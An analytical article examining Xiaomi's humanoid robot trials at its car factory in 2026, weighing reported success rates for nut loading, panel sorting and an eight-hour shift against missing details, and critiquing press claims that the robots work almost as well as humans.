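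With 142 cycles, the standard error of the success rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so the robots' long-run rate under the same conditions could plausibly have been anywhere from 85% to 95%. The three-hour run was too short to determine the rate to a tenth of a percentage point, as reported in the 90.2% figure.

A failure rate of 9.8% means about one failure every ten cycles, or every 13 minutes. At a 98% success rate, the average gap grows to 50 cycles, a little over an hour. These intervals indicate how often somebody might have to attend to the station. Lei said in March that the mean time between failures was improving, but Zhang and Xing report no figure for it.

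Lei also wrote in that article that 10,000 failures may be acceptable for one success in a laboratory, whereas a factory needs 10,000 successes out of 10,000. A robot with a 98% success rate would fail about 200 times in 10,000 cycles. For a 50% chance of completing 10,000 in a row, it could fail only about once in 14,400 cycles. No production process is perfect, and Lei was presumably making a point about reliability rather than setting a target, but a robot may still have to improve a great deal after it reaches 98%.

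### Learning from attempts

For the March trial, Xiaomi combined Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, using a reward signal that scores how well each attempt worked. Imitating recorded demonstrations can teach a robot roughly how to place a nut. Reinforcement learning can then improve details that are hard to demonstrate, such as how to respond when a nut catches on a pin.

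Xiaomi's diagram of the training, which ChinaEVHome reproduced, has two main parts, an "actor" that produces movements and a "critic" that judges them. In the standard form of this method, the critic estimates the future reward of making movement $a$ in situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward received $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 point for a properly seated nut and $\gamma$ is 0.99, success after 50 steps is worth about 0.61 and success after 100 steps about 0.37. Training therefore favours fast, reliable movements, which suits a station with a time limit, although Xiaomi may have defined its rewards differently.

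The diagram labels the process "offline-to-online". This kind of training starts with recorded attempts, then continues with new ones that the robot makes itself. The first stage is safer and cheaper because a badly trained network can't damage anything while it learns from recordings. The second is necessary because the recordings won't include every mistake the new network makes. Xiaomi says the approach reduces the need for teleoperation.

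### Sight, touch and joint position

The robot has cameras in its head and at its wrists, touch sensors in its fingertips and joint-position sensors. Each has a weakness at this station. Changes in lighting can affect the cameras, and the hand or the fixture can block their view of the nut. The touch sensors can still detect the nut, but an accidental bump against nearby equipment may produce a similar signal to contact with the pin. Combining the signals helps the system tell these situations apart.

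Xiaomi's TacRefineNet model uses touch data from the robot's fingertips to adjust the grasp. This addresses the varying grip, because the system can't align the splines until it has a rough estimate of how the nut sits in the hand.

According to Xiaomi Tech, the combined sensing also supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. Each attempt has to be checked to see whether the nut is properly seated, and automating this check makes it practical to learn from many attempts. But if the check repeatedly passed loose nuts, the network would learn to place nuts loosely.

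### Keeping the robot upright

A humanoid robot's centre of gravity shifts when it stretches out an arm, and pressing a nut onto a pin pushes back on its body. Xiaomi used a separate whole-body controller to help the robot keep its balance. The robot worked in one spot at the nut station and did not have to walk around during the task, according to *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, 2026).

One part of the controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem with four strict levels of priority: balance, safety, the task and everything else. It does this with null-space projection, a method that lets a lower priority use only the freedom that the higher ones leave over. In its simplest form, with two levels, the calculation is

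$$\dot q=J_1^{+}\dot x_1+(I-J_1^{+}J_1)\,z$$

Here $\dot q$ is the set of joint speeds and $\dot x_1$ is the motion that the top priority requires. The matrix $J_1$ converts joint speeds into that motion, and its pseudoinverse $J_1^{+}$ converts the motion back into joint speeds. $z$ contains the joint speeds that would best serve the lower priority. The expression in brackets removes any part of $z$ that would interfere with $\dot x_1$. If reaching further for a nut would tip the robot over, the robot limits its reach to keep its balance.

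Each solution takes less than a millisecond, so the controller can correct the robot's posture about a thousand times a second. The VLA's network is far larger and could not plausibly run at that rate, which is a good reason to keep the two systems separate.

The other part of the controller is a network that learned to balance by reinforcement learning in simulation, where it had to recover from random pushes and failures. Xiaomi then used it on the real robot without further training. The reported number of simulated disturbances ranges from "millions" in Robotics and Automation News to hundreds of millions in Humanoid.guide and billions in Xiaomi Tech. The translation of large Chinese numbers may explain some of the difference.

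Xiaomi has not shown how much each part of the system contributed to the 90.2%. A run without touch sensing, or with imitation alone, would have helped to separate their effects. The trial is therefore evidence for the combined system, and only indirect evidence for Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

### The rise to 98%

The 98% that Xiaomi announced on 14 July is also a rate for both sides together. 凤凰网 quotes the company as saying that only the last percentage point between the robot and human workers kept the robot from a permanent job. Lei attributed the improvement to four months of "internship", while the company's update attributed it to a quarter's work.

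Failures fell by about four-fifths, from 9.8% of cycles to 2%. If the July test also covered 142 cycles, about three would have failed, compared with 14 in March. The gap of 7.8 points would then be nearly three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the July test lasted only an hour, or about 47 cycles, the gap would be more than twice its standard error. The more serious doubt is whether the two tests took place under the same conditions.

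Accounts of what changed are fairly general. 钟 (2026), in *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」*, attributes the rise to data collected on the real line and repeated revisions of the motion-control software. These helped the robot locate parts more precisely, adjust its grip and respond to changes as the line ran. This is plausible, since problems with grip and alignment were among the main causes of failure in March. But 钟 gives no breakdown of the improvement, so it is unclear whether jams, loose fits or missed pins became rarer.

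Clubic linked the 98% rate to reinforcement learning and the combination of vision and touch. Xiaomi had already described both in March, when the rate was 90.2%, so their presence alone can't explain the increase, though both may well have improved since then.

Changes to the robot itself, such as better fingers, could also have raised the success rate, just as better software could. Assembly Magazine (2026) identified the March machines as CyberOne, a humanoid that Xiaomi had shown before, and Clubic used the same name in July. But Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that Xiaomi's July announcement did not name the robot, and Xiaomi has not confirmed which AI model was running by then.

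### The conditions behind the two figures

Xiaomi published less about the July result than about the March one.

| | March | July |
|---|---|---|
| Success on both sides | 90.2% | 98% |
| Length of the test | 3 hours | Not given |
| Cycle time | Within 76 seconds | Not given |
| Number of cycles | Not given; about 142 by estimate | Not given |
| What counted as a failure | Not given | Not given |
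| Human interventions | Not given | Not given |

Xiaomi called the March run autonomous, which suggests that nobody was steering the robots but leaves open whether a worker cleared a jammed nut or straightened a loose one. Christa raises the same question about July and adds that nobody outside the company has reviewed the figure.

Such details could account for the whole improvement. Suppose the robots failed in 14 of 142 cycles and workers corrected 11 of those failures in time for the tightening machine. If only the other three counted as failures, the success rate would be 97.9%, even though the robots had not improved. There is no evidence that Xiaomi counted this way, and it used the same name for the measure both times, which suggests the method did not change. Xiaomi could settle the question by publishing the number of interventions.

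The missing cycle time is just as important. Parolari's headline puts the 76-second cycle and the 98% together, but the first figure belongs to the March announcement and the second to the July one. A slower robot has more time to line up the splines, and it may also have time to try again. If a first attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a second attempt rescues a fraction $r$ of the failures, the overall success rate is

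$$p+(1-p)r$$

With $p$ at 90.2%, a second attempt that worked four times out of five would bring the total to 98%, even if the robots' first attempts did not improve.

A second attempt would still be an advance if it fitted within the 76 seconds, because the factory only needs the nut in place before the tightening starts. It would be much less useful if the robot needed 100 seconds, since the line would have to wait or a person would have to take over. Xiaomi may well have kept to the same pace in July, since the robots were working at the same station and in March it had named speed and success rate as the two main obstacles. But without a published cycle time, the 98% shows only that the robots could place the nuts more reliably, not necessarily as fast as the line requires.

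## Sorting panels, folding bins and the eight-hour shift

Xiaomi's July 2026 announcement also covered two new factory jobs. In one, a humanoid robot takes side panels for a car's centre console out of a bin and puts them in the right slots of a rack. In the other, it folds empty parts bins for return. TechNode reported a 90% success rate for each. Xiaomi compared its robots with human workers only on the nut task, so it gave no human success rate for these two jobs. In November, the company announced that two robots had sorted panels for a full eight-hour shift.

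### Soft panels and narrow slots

The panel station is in the final assembly workshop. Car makers call this work sequencing. Parts arrive in bulk, and someone has to arrange them in the order the production line needs. According to 辛, the robot gets the panel and slot numbers directly from the factory's computer system, so it doesn't have to read a paper list. It still has to pick out the right panel, turn to the rack and push the panel into a narrow slot.

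A nut is rigid, so three numbers for position and three for orientation describe where all of it is. The panels are long, thin and soft, so a panel's shape depends on where the robot holds it and how it moves. The position of the robot's hand is therefore not enough to locate the panel's far end.

Length also magnifies small errors. If a robot holds a 50-centimetre panel at one end and its hand is 2 degrees off, the other end will be about 1.7 centimetres out of place, even before the panel sags. That could easily jam it against the edge of the slot.

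When a panel jams, the robot senses the resistance, changes its aim slightly and tries again. Xiaomi calls this an "active compliance strategy". A common way to make a robot arm compliant is to control it so that it behaves like a spring. In one direction, the force is

$$F=K\,(x_{\text{target}}-x)$$

where $x$ is the hand's actual position, $x_{\text{target}}$ is where the hand should be, and $K$ is the stiffness. Suppose the edge of the slot stops the hand one centimetre short. With a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the arm would push with 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram sack, and would bend or damage the panel. With a stiffness of 500, it would push with only 5 newtons. The panel would survive, and the direction of the force would help show which way to move it. Xiaomi's own controller may work differently.

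To reach panels at the far side of the bin, the robot leans forward and rests a hand on the bin's edge for extra support. This helps it keep its balance, which Xiaomi's whole-body controller also had to do at the nut station, but it leaves only one hand free for the panel.

The robot can also shift a panel within its hand before placing it, using the positions of its finger joints to work out how the panel is lying. Otherwise, it would have to correct a poor grip by moving its whole arm, or put the panel down and pick it up again.

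### Two robots and a folding bin

At the bin station, one robot sets an empty bin in front of a second robot, which folds it. The factory system coordinates the two robots by sharing their status. 辛 notes that few public demonstrations of humanoids at work have included this kind of coordination.

The handover adds a way to fail. If the first robot puts the bin down crooked, the second may not be able to fold it, and if either robot stops, the other soon has to wait. It is unclear whether the 90% covers both robots' work or just the folding. It is also unclear how Xiaomi counts attempts that staff rescue remotely.

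Humanoid.guide called the two 90% rates early figures for a car production line, but found the mix of jobs more informative than a staged walking demonstration. That seems right, though at 90% success a robot's usefulness depends heavily on whether it can correct its own failures.

### Fifteen minutes on video

In July, Xiaomi also published a continuous 15-minute video of panel sorting. 辛 describes it as the first such recording under the complex conditions of a car factory. TechNode, citing the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, reported a similar claim that no humanoid had previously worked on flexible parts in a car factory continuously for a long period.

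Xiaomi's claim may be true, but it is narrow. *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that robots from the Chinese company Agibot did factory work on a three-hour livestream in July 2025. They moved over 800 boxes per shift between assembly stations. The livestream doesn't contradict Xiaomi's claim, because boxes are easier to handle than soft panels and the article does not describe the site as a car factory. But it shows that 15 minutes was not especially long for a recording of robots at work.

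Like the suitcase video, the 15-minute recording is weak evidence of reliability. A robot that handled one panel a minute with a 90% success rate would get through 15 panels without a failure in about 21% of runs, so recording a flawless video might take only a few tries.

### Eight hours in November

On 3 November, Xiaomi released footage of a much longer run at the same station. According to 中财网's *小米机器人首次挑战8小时稳定作业 机器人应用加速落地* (2026), Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, wrote that the robots had attempted eight hours of stable work for the first time and had met the station's needs for the whole day. Xiaomi called the result an initial validation.

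The fullest account, a 凤凰网 report of 5 November, describes two full-size humanoids working in parallel. Driverless carts brought the panels, and the robots started unloading them when a cart arrived. Once a batch was complete, the full cart drove away and an empty one took its place, without anyone scanning a code or pressing a button.

When a panel stuck, the robot pulled it partly out, changed the angle of its wrist and pushed it in again. If a panel fell on the floor, a third robot on wheels came to clear it up. 凤凰网 says a conventional automated arm would instead stop and wait for a worker to reset it. That is fair for an arm that repeats a fixed movement, but some industrial arms have force sensors and can search for a fit.

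| | The eight-hour run |
|---|---|
| Number of panels | Not given |
| Success rate | Not given |
| Pace | No figure; enough for the station's daily needs, according to Xiaomi |
| Stoppages | Only for charging, according to 凤凰网 |
| Human help | None, according to Xiaomi |

The first two gaps were clear by early November. The electric-car site Electrek pointed out that Xiaomi had given neither a part count nor a success rate (Maxam 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). After the March nut trial, eWeek's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* had listed basic details that would help distinguish a trial from a showcase, including hours per shift, completed cycles and what happens when a part is misaligned. The November footage gave the hours and showed the robots dealing with misaligned parts, but the number of cycles was still missing.

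The factory's speed gives a rough upper limit on how many panels the line could have needed. At its fastest, the factory makes a car every 76 seconds, or about 379 in eight hours. If each car needs a left and a right panel, the station would have to supply 758, one every 38 seconds. With both robots working, each would have 76 seconds per panel. The real number could be much lower if the line ran slowly that day or only some cars needed panels from this station.

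### No human help

Parolari wrote in July that human intervention was still necessary in Xiaomi's trials. 凤凰网 reported that safety staff stood by for the whole shift in November and never had to step in.

This would be a large improvement. At a 90% success rate, robots that sorted only 100 panels would fail about ten times on average, and their chance of no failures would be less than one in 30,000. A shift without help would probably mean that the robots failed fairly often but recovered by themselves, or that they had become much more reliable since July. The footage of jammed panels and the wheeled helper supports the first explanation, but both may be true.

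A robot can also work a full shift without help and still make errors. If it puts the wrong panel in a slot, nothing jams and nobody has to step in. A worker on the line finds the mistake later, when reaching for the panel. For a sequencing job, the share of panels in the correct slots is therefore at least as important as the number of interventions, but Xiaomi has not published that share.

The video can't settle the matter, because Xiaomi sped it up 10 to 100 times. At 100 times, a video with 30 frames a second shows one frame for every 3.3 seconds of work, so a worker who straightened a panel in three seconds might not appear at all. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but viewers have to rely on Xiaomi's word.

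### What eight hours adds

The longer run is still much better evidence than the 15-minute video, because some problems are too rare to appear in a quarter of an hour. Suppose the robots need help at random moments, $\lambda$ times an hour on average. The chance that they work for $t$ hours without help is

$$P=e^{-\lambda t}$$

A robot that needed help once every two hours on average would have an 88% chance of working for 15 minutes without it, but only a 2% chance of working for eight hours.

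The same formula shows what a successful run can rule out. If robots needed help every five minutes on average, they would have a 5% chance of getting through 15 minutes without it. They would have the same chance of getting through eight hours if they needed help every 2 hours 40 minutes on average. By the usual 5% standard, 15 minutes without help is therefore evidence that robots don't need it more than about 12 times an hour, and eight hours without help is evidence that they don't need it more than about three times a shift. A single shift can't show whether they need help three times a shift or once a month, which a factory manager would want to know.

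The calculation assumes that Xiaomi did not choose the best of several runs. Xiaomi describes the shift as its first attempt at eight hours, so selection is less of a concern here than with the 15-minute video, but the company could still have started other runs and abandoned them early.

A short video can't test charging either. According to 凤凰网, a robot that ran low on power walked to a charger by itself while the other kept the station going. Maxam writes that Xiaomi did not explain how the batteries lasted, but cites a Japanese blog post that puts the two charges at 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes. If those times are right, the robots can work for about three hours on one charge. The March nut trial was about that long, so it might have needed no charging.

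While one robot charges, the other has to keep up alone or use panels that the pair sorted earlier. This would be demanding at one panel every 38 seconds. The published accounts omit how long charging took and whether the pace dropped, so it is hard to tell how much spare capacity the pair had.

Longer runs also expose the robots to changes such as warming motors, worn fingertips and batches of panels that are slightly stiffer than usual. An eight-hour shift includes some of these changes, but wear usually takes longer to show.

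### Which robot did the work

Between the July figures and the November shift, Xiaomi showed a new version of its CyberOne humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. It is about 1.70 metres tall, weighs 66 kilograms and has 66 movable joints, half of them in the hands. eWeek reported that it worked as a florist on the stand, picking up bouquets, adding scented sheets and handing the flowers to visitors. Xiaomi said that a large AI model, rather than preset scripts, controlled these movements.

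eWeek describes this robot as the one that had trained in the factory for about four months. A 凤凰网 report of 3 November likewise says that Xiaomi's "new-generation" robot worked the eight-hour shift, and Gasgoo refers to the "latest Xiaomi robot". The November machines were therefore probably the August version or something close to it. The link to the earlier trials is weaker. Xiaomi could have had prototypes of the new robot in the factory before August, but it could also have used older machines and transferred what it learned. If the hardware changed between March and November, some of the progress may have come from better hands or joints rather than better software.

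The reports are least clear about the robots' hands. 辛's July article describes dexterous hands that adjust the panels, whereas 凤凰网 mentions suction cups slipping in its account of the November shift. The robots may have used suction as well as fingers, or the reporter may have chosen the wrong word. Suction would make a thin, smooth panel easier to pick up but probably harder to reposition in the hand.

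In October, Xiaomi also presented a new hand with 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). A pair would have 42, more than the August robot has in both hands. Xiaomi based the design on the movements and forces that assembly workers use. To train the hand, the company collected and analysed data on 1,827 of the 2,579 standard work procedures in 16 typical sections of the final assembly workshop. 凤凰网 does not say that the robots used this hand during the shift.

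Lei said in November that the humanoid can move to other jobs and settings without hardware changes. Its work at the nut, panel and bin stations makes this plausible for a few jobs, but the success rates don't show how long the robot takes to learn a new job or whether Xiaomi had to adapt the stations. Xiaomi also hasn't named the AI model that controlled the robot during the shift.

### Other robots in factories

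The closest comparison is Figure 03, a humanoid from the American company Figure. Boeriu (2026) reports in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* that it began sequencing parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in June 2026. Küstür (2026) explains in *BMW’nin yeni fabrika çalışanı Figure 03 robotu oldu* that mixed parts arrive in large containers and the robot puts them one by one on trolleys. An automatic tugger train or transport robot then takes them to the line. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW had begun testing humanoids at Spartanburg about two years earlier and was expanding its tests there and at Leipzig. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success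 in a proof of concept.

Agibot has published more demanding figures from outside the car industry, including the kinds of numbers that are missing for Xiaomi's eight-hour shift. Eight of its robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts around the clock on a tablet-computer line from 23 to 28 June, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). In an April press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, the company gives a success rate above 99.9%, more than 140 hours of operation, downtime losses below 4%, 19 to 20 seconds per operation and up to 310 units an hour. At 19 seconds per operation, one robot handling one unit at a time could manage only about 190 units an hour, so the higher figure must involve several units at once or more than one robot.

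Ranking these robots by their success rates of 99.9%, 98%, 96% and 90% would be a mistake. In the same announcement, Xiaomi reported that its own robots scored 98% on nuts and 90% on panels, and that gap probably reflects the jobs more than the machines. The companies may also count different things. A robot that packs each part correctly 96% of the time will pack only 66% of ten-part boxes without a mistake, and a company could report either number. The rates also depend on time limits, retries and when a person steps in.

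### Whether Xiaomi matched Figure 03

辛 wrote in July that Xiaomi was the only robot maker to have handled a factory job as difficult as Figure 03's at BMW, and that its robot had shown more lasting stability. The claim about difficulty has some basis, since both robots take parts out of containers and arrange them for the line. In November, 凤凰网 also described the two companies' work as fairly similar.

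However, doing similar work doesn't mean the robots perform equally well. 辛 gives no success rate, pace or number of parts for Figure 03, and bases the claim of greater stability on the length of Xiaomi's video. Video length doesn't show how reliable a robot is, because a company can publish a short clip of a robot that works all day or a long one of a robot that worked well once. It is also debatable which task is harder. Xiaomi's panels are soft and have to fit narrow slots, which makes them harder to handle, but the mixed parts at BMW may be harder to recognise and grasp.

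Owning the factory does give Xiaomi an advantage. 凤凰网 argues that BMW can lend Figure a workstation but is unlikely to open all its production data to an outside company, whereas Xiaomi can connect its robots directly to its own systems. This probably made the automatic cart changes easier to arrange. It also gives Xiaomi's engineers ready access to data from every failure, though it doesn't make the robot itself better at handling parts.

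The eight-hour shift is stronger evidence of endurance than anything 辛 had in July, but it doesn't establish that Xiaomi matched or overtook Figure. To test that, both companies' robots would have to sort the same parts into the same racks at the same pace, while someone counted misplaced parts and human interventions. The evidence so far supports only the claim that Xiaomi's robots do a similar kind of job.

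## "Almost as well as a human": the press accounts and the comparison behind them

Xiaomi has published one comparison between its robots and people. At the nut station, the company put the robots' success rate at 98%, one percentage point below the rate for people doing the job by hand. Clubic's 19 July headline that a Xiaomi robot works almost as well as a human in the factory is based on that comparison.

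### What Clubic got right and wrong

Most of the details in Clubic's article are accurate. Xiaomi did report a rise from 90.2% to 98% in four months, and a 90% success rate for sorting flexible parts. The article also correctly links the 76-second pace to the three-hour trial in March. In a photo caption, it attributes the human comparison to Xiaomi and limits the comparison to "this same task".

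The headline has no such limit. By July the robots were also doing two other jobs in the factory, with a 90% success rate at each, and Xiaomi gave no human rate for either. If workers put 99% of panels in the right slots, the robots would make ten times as many mistakes. Xiaomi's figures therefore support the headline for at most one of the three jobs.

Clubic also incorrectly wrote that the machine "a serré" (tightened) the nuts. The robots only load them, and automatic equipment tightens them. The article's summary correctly uses "poser" (to place). Tightening largely determines whether the joint holds, since a loose nut can work free and too much force can strip the thread. Readers who think the robot tightens the nuts would believe Xiaomi trusts it with a more critical job than it does.

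The mistake had already appeared in March, when the French-language site Aruco reported that the robots installed and tightened the nuts. Aruco added that the robots could do about 90% of the assembly work in three hours, but Xiaomi's 90.2% is the success rate for one small step.

### What the 99% counts

Chinese reports call the robots' rate a success rate (成功率) and the workers' rate a "manual-work pass rate" (人工作业合格率), as 辛 put it on the day of the announcement. TechNode translated the second term as "qualification rate", which readers could mistake for a measure of the workers' training. 钟 gives the human level as 99%.

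Factories commonly use "pass rate" to mean the share of finished work that meets the required standard, while "success rate" usually means the share of attempts that succeed. A worker who drops a nut, picks up another and seats it properly has made one failed attempt but produced a good result. Xiaomi has not explained whether it counted such cases the same way for people and robots.

The unit of counting could matter even more. The robots' 98% covers both sides of the station together. If the workers' 99% is a rate for single nuts, and mistakes on the two sides are independent, their rate for both sides is

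$$0.99^2 = 0.980$$

The robots would then already be level with the workers. If Xiaomi counted both sides together for people too, the one-point gap is real.

Other differences could make the comparison too favourable to the robots. Parolari describes the human figure as a standard that Xiaomi attributes to experienced workers. If 99% is the minimum workers have to meet rather than their measured rate, they may be more than one point ahead of the robots. The robots' rate may also include attempts that staff saved from failure.

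Rounding adds to the uncertainty. Xiaomi gave the March rate to a tenth of a percentage point but the July rate only as a whole number. If 98% and 99% are both rounded, the true gap could be from almost zero to almost two percentage points.

Even with identical counting rules, it takes many cycles to measure a gap this small. With $n$ cycles each for the robots and the workers, the standard error of the gap is

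$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98\times 0.02+0.99\times 0.01}{n}}$$

For a one-point gap between the two rates to be twice its standard error, the robots and the people would each have to do about 1,200 cycles. At 76 seconds per cycle, that is about 25 hours of work for each group. Xiaomi has not published the number of cycles behind either rate.

### Eight failures or four

Suppose the two rates do count the same thing. At the factory's fastest pace, an eight-hour shift has about 379 cycles.

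| | Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Chance of a shift without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, March | 90.2% | 37 | 13 minutes | Practically zero |
| Robots, July | 98% | 8 | 1 hour 3 minutes | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Workers | 99% | 4 | 2 hours 7 minutes | About 1 in 45 |

The phrase "almost as well" makes it easy to overlook that the robots would fail twice as often as the workers. In March, though, they would have failed more than nine times as often, and by July they had closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap. A factory manager deciding whether to use the robots would care more about the remaining gap, while an engineer judging the rate of progress would care more about how much it had narrowed.

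These are projections, since Xiaomi has not reported an eight-hour shift at the nut station.

The four extra failures could matter a little or a lot, depending on how they are fixed. If somebody nearby can straighten a nut in five seconds, they add 20 seconds of work per shift. If every failure stops the line for two minutes, the robots' eight failures stop it for 16 minutes, long enough to build nearly 13 cars at the fastest pace, and the workers' four stop it for eight minutes. The same failure may also cause less delay when a person makes it, because a person who feels a nut catch can often fix it before it holds up the line.

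### What a full comparison would include

To show that a robot works almost as well as a person, Xiaomi would have to compare more than success rates.

| What to compare | What Xiaomi has reported for its robots |
|---|---|
| Pace | Within 76 seconds at the nut station in March; no figure for July |
| Failures that stop the line | Nothing |
| Recovery from errors | Examples of robots correcting badly placed nuts and jammed panels, but no recovery rate |
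| Supervision | No interventions during the November panel shift; no figure for the July nut result |
| Range of tasks | Success rates at three stations, with a human rate for only one |
| Cost | Nothing |

Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Join Xiaomi EV Line as ‘Interns’* noted after the March trial that humans could do the task faster, although the robots kept up with the line. Working faster doesn't produce more cars if the next car body arrives at the same time anyway, but it gives a worker time to correct a mistake, fetch more parts or help at the next station. If loading both nuts took a person 30 seconds, for instance, 46 seconds of each cycle would be left.

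A robot that works alone for hours replaces some human labour, but one that needs a person beside it may increase the labour the station requires. Xiaomi had safety staff stand by in November, which is a sensible precaution in a trial, but a fair comparison would count the safety staff's hours.

A worker can also notice a cracked casting, cover for an absent colleague or learn a new job from a short demonstration, none of which a station's success rate measures. Xiaomi's robots went from one station to three in four months, which is real progress in range, but a typical assembly worker could probably learn all three jobs within days.

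The cost of a shift with robots is roughly

$$C=R+hW+kF$$

where $R$ is the cost of the robots for one shift, including repairs and electricity, $h$ is the number of hours that people spend attending to them, $W$ is the hourly wage, $k$ is the number of failures and $F$ is the average cost of a failure. The July result gives an estimate only for $k$, about eight. The robots are still prototypes, so even Xiaomi may not have a useful figure for $R$ yet.

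### Headlines that went further

Some outlets made broader claims than Clubic. Jin (2026) reported on the Russian site iXBT that the robots were ready for large-scale deployment, in an article titled *Роботы Xiaomi уже приблизились по возможностям к людям на производстве* ("Xiaomi's robots have already come close to people's capabilities in production"). According to its subtitle, though, developers are still refining the control model. In August, eWeek reported that Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, considered humanoid robots some way from mass commercialisation, which is hard to reconcile with Jin's account.

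Jin also described the nut station as a set of machines for cutting threads in nuts, and put the success rates for the other two jobs above 90%, while Xiaomi had reported exactly 90%. Jin's source was a Chinese technology site, so translation may have introduced some of these changes. None is large, but together they make the job sound harder, the results better and the product more finished than Xiaomi had announced.

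Qué!'s *El robot humanoide de Xiaomi ya trabaja a tiempo completo* (2026) reported that the robot was already working full time in July and was no longer an intern. Xiaomi, however, said the robots were still one percentage point short of a permanent job, and it did not announce a first eight-hour shift until November. By then the Spanish site had become more cautious, and its *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) mentions doubts about how much real autonomy the video shows.

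Press reports can also present the success rate of one station as that of the whole robot. When Xiaomi showed its new humanoid at the IFA trade fair in Berlin in September, 류 (2026), in *[IFA2026]샤오미, 휴머노이드 '사이버원' 첫 해외 공개…“작업 성공률 98%”*, gave the robot a "task success rate" of 98% in the headline but explained in the text that the figure came from the nut process. Gagadget, a Ukrainian technology site, had already written in August that the new humanoid worked in the factory almost as effectively as a human. Pictures at IFA and in many August reports showed the new robot, although Xiaomi had not said which robot achieved the July result.

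Parolari's article for Gizmodo en Español is one of the more careful accounts, and more careful than Clubic's headline. Parolari explains that other machinery fastens the nuts and that the robots have not replaced Xiaomi's workers. Parolari also notes that two failures in every hundred attempts are still significant on a line that can produce thousands of units.

### How the new model got into the story

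Xiaomi announced the factory results on 14 July, a model called Xiaomi-Robotics-U0 on 15 July and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 16 July. U0 has 38 billion parameters and, according to 辛, helps generate training data for robots. No published account describes it controlling the factory robots.

辛's launch-day article on Xiaomi-Robotics-1 presents the three announcements as the body, data and model of one system. 辛 uses the factory results to represent the body, reminding readers that the robots' "assembly success rate" was approaching the human level, and then describes the new model as the "brain". Readers could easily conclude that the new model had produced the 98%, though 辛 doesn't claim that it did.

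Christa's summary on the industry site all-about-industries opens with the factory's 98% and then covers the two models under "On the software side". Again there is no explicit claim that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ran the robots, but the layout suggests it. The factory's 98% success rate and the model's 57.4% in a simulated kitchen come from different tasks and, as far as Xiaomi has disclosed, from different systems. A reader who attributed both to Xiaomi-Robotics-1 might conclude that it does better in reality than in simulation.

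The confusion returned in November. Gasgoo reported that Xiaomi received two awards at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November, one of them for the technology behind its general-purpose robot model. The company also announced the eight-hour shift and the apartment trial there. Maxam's summary then listed the eight-hour shift, the rise to 98% and the pre-training of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 one after another. Further down, it placed the model "beyond the factory floor", in the staff apartments.

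### Which model ran the factory robots

Xiaomi has named a model for only one of its factory results.

| Date | Result | Model named for the factory robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 90.2% on nuts | Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with TacRefineNet for touch |
| 14 July | 98% on nuts, 90% on panels and bins | None |
| 18 August | The same results, in a report to investors | None |
| 3 November | Eight-hour panel shift | None |

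Xiaomi's investor report, *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), describes Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and the factory results in the same paragraph but does not connect them. It credits the model with first place on RoboCasa365, then begins a new sentence about how Xiaomi "demonstrated our robotics capabilities" in the factory. The missing connection is useful evidence because Xiaomi wrote the report and had every reason to mention a success for its newest model. The report also leaves out the comparison with human workers, which was the most quotable part of the July announcement.

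In their coverage of the November announcement, Gasgoo and 凤凰网 also connect Xiaomi-Robotics-1 only with the apartments. 凤凰网 describes the factory shift at length without naming the model used there. Xiaomi did not explicitly link Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to the factory robots in its July, August or November announcements.

The missing link doesn't prove that Xiaomi kept the new model out of the factory. The company had Xiaomi-Robotics-1 before announcing it, so the two days between the factory results and the launch don't rule out its use there. By November, the engineers had had months to adapt it.

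However, the July nut result seems more likely to have come from a later version of the March system. Xiaomi described the rise to 98% as four months of improvement at the same station. In late August, eWeek still associated the humanoid with "models such as Xiaomi-Robotics-0" and mentioned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 separately. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would also have needed considerable adaptation. Its training data came from handheld grippers and from wheeled and two-armed robots, whereas the nut job requires fingers with touch sensors and a humanoid that can keep its balance.

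It is harder to tell whether the robots used the new model in the November shift. Sorting panels depends more on seeing and reaching than loading nuts does, so it is a better match for the new model's training. But in the same announcement, Xiaomi said which model it used in the apartments and not which it used in the factory, which is weak evidence that the factory used something else.

Even if Xiaomi confirmed a link, the 98% would measure Xiaomi-Robotics-1 together with touch sensing, trial-and-error training at one station and a separate balance controller, rather than the model alone.

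### Whether factory work trained the new model

Christa also treats both new models as evidence that Xiaomi improves its robots with "real operational data from its own production". The published list of training data for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 doesn't support this.

People recorded the pre-training data with handheld grippers, so it did not come from factory robots. Maxam's description of the 100,000 hours as "real-world robot data" is wrong for the same reason. The 1,700 settings include industrial sites, some of which may have been Xiaomi's own plants. If so, the model learned from people using grippers there, not from the humanoid robots' work.

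Post-training did include robot data, but Xiaomi recorded its more than 7,200 hours of it in homes. 辛 also lists over 1,000 hours of hand-labelled gripper recordings and public robot datasets such as Bridge V2, RT-1 and DROID. These categories make up the roughly 10,000 hours of post-training data, and none of them is production data from the car factory.

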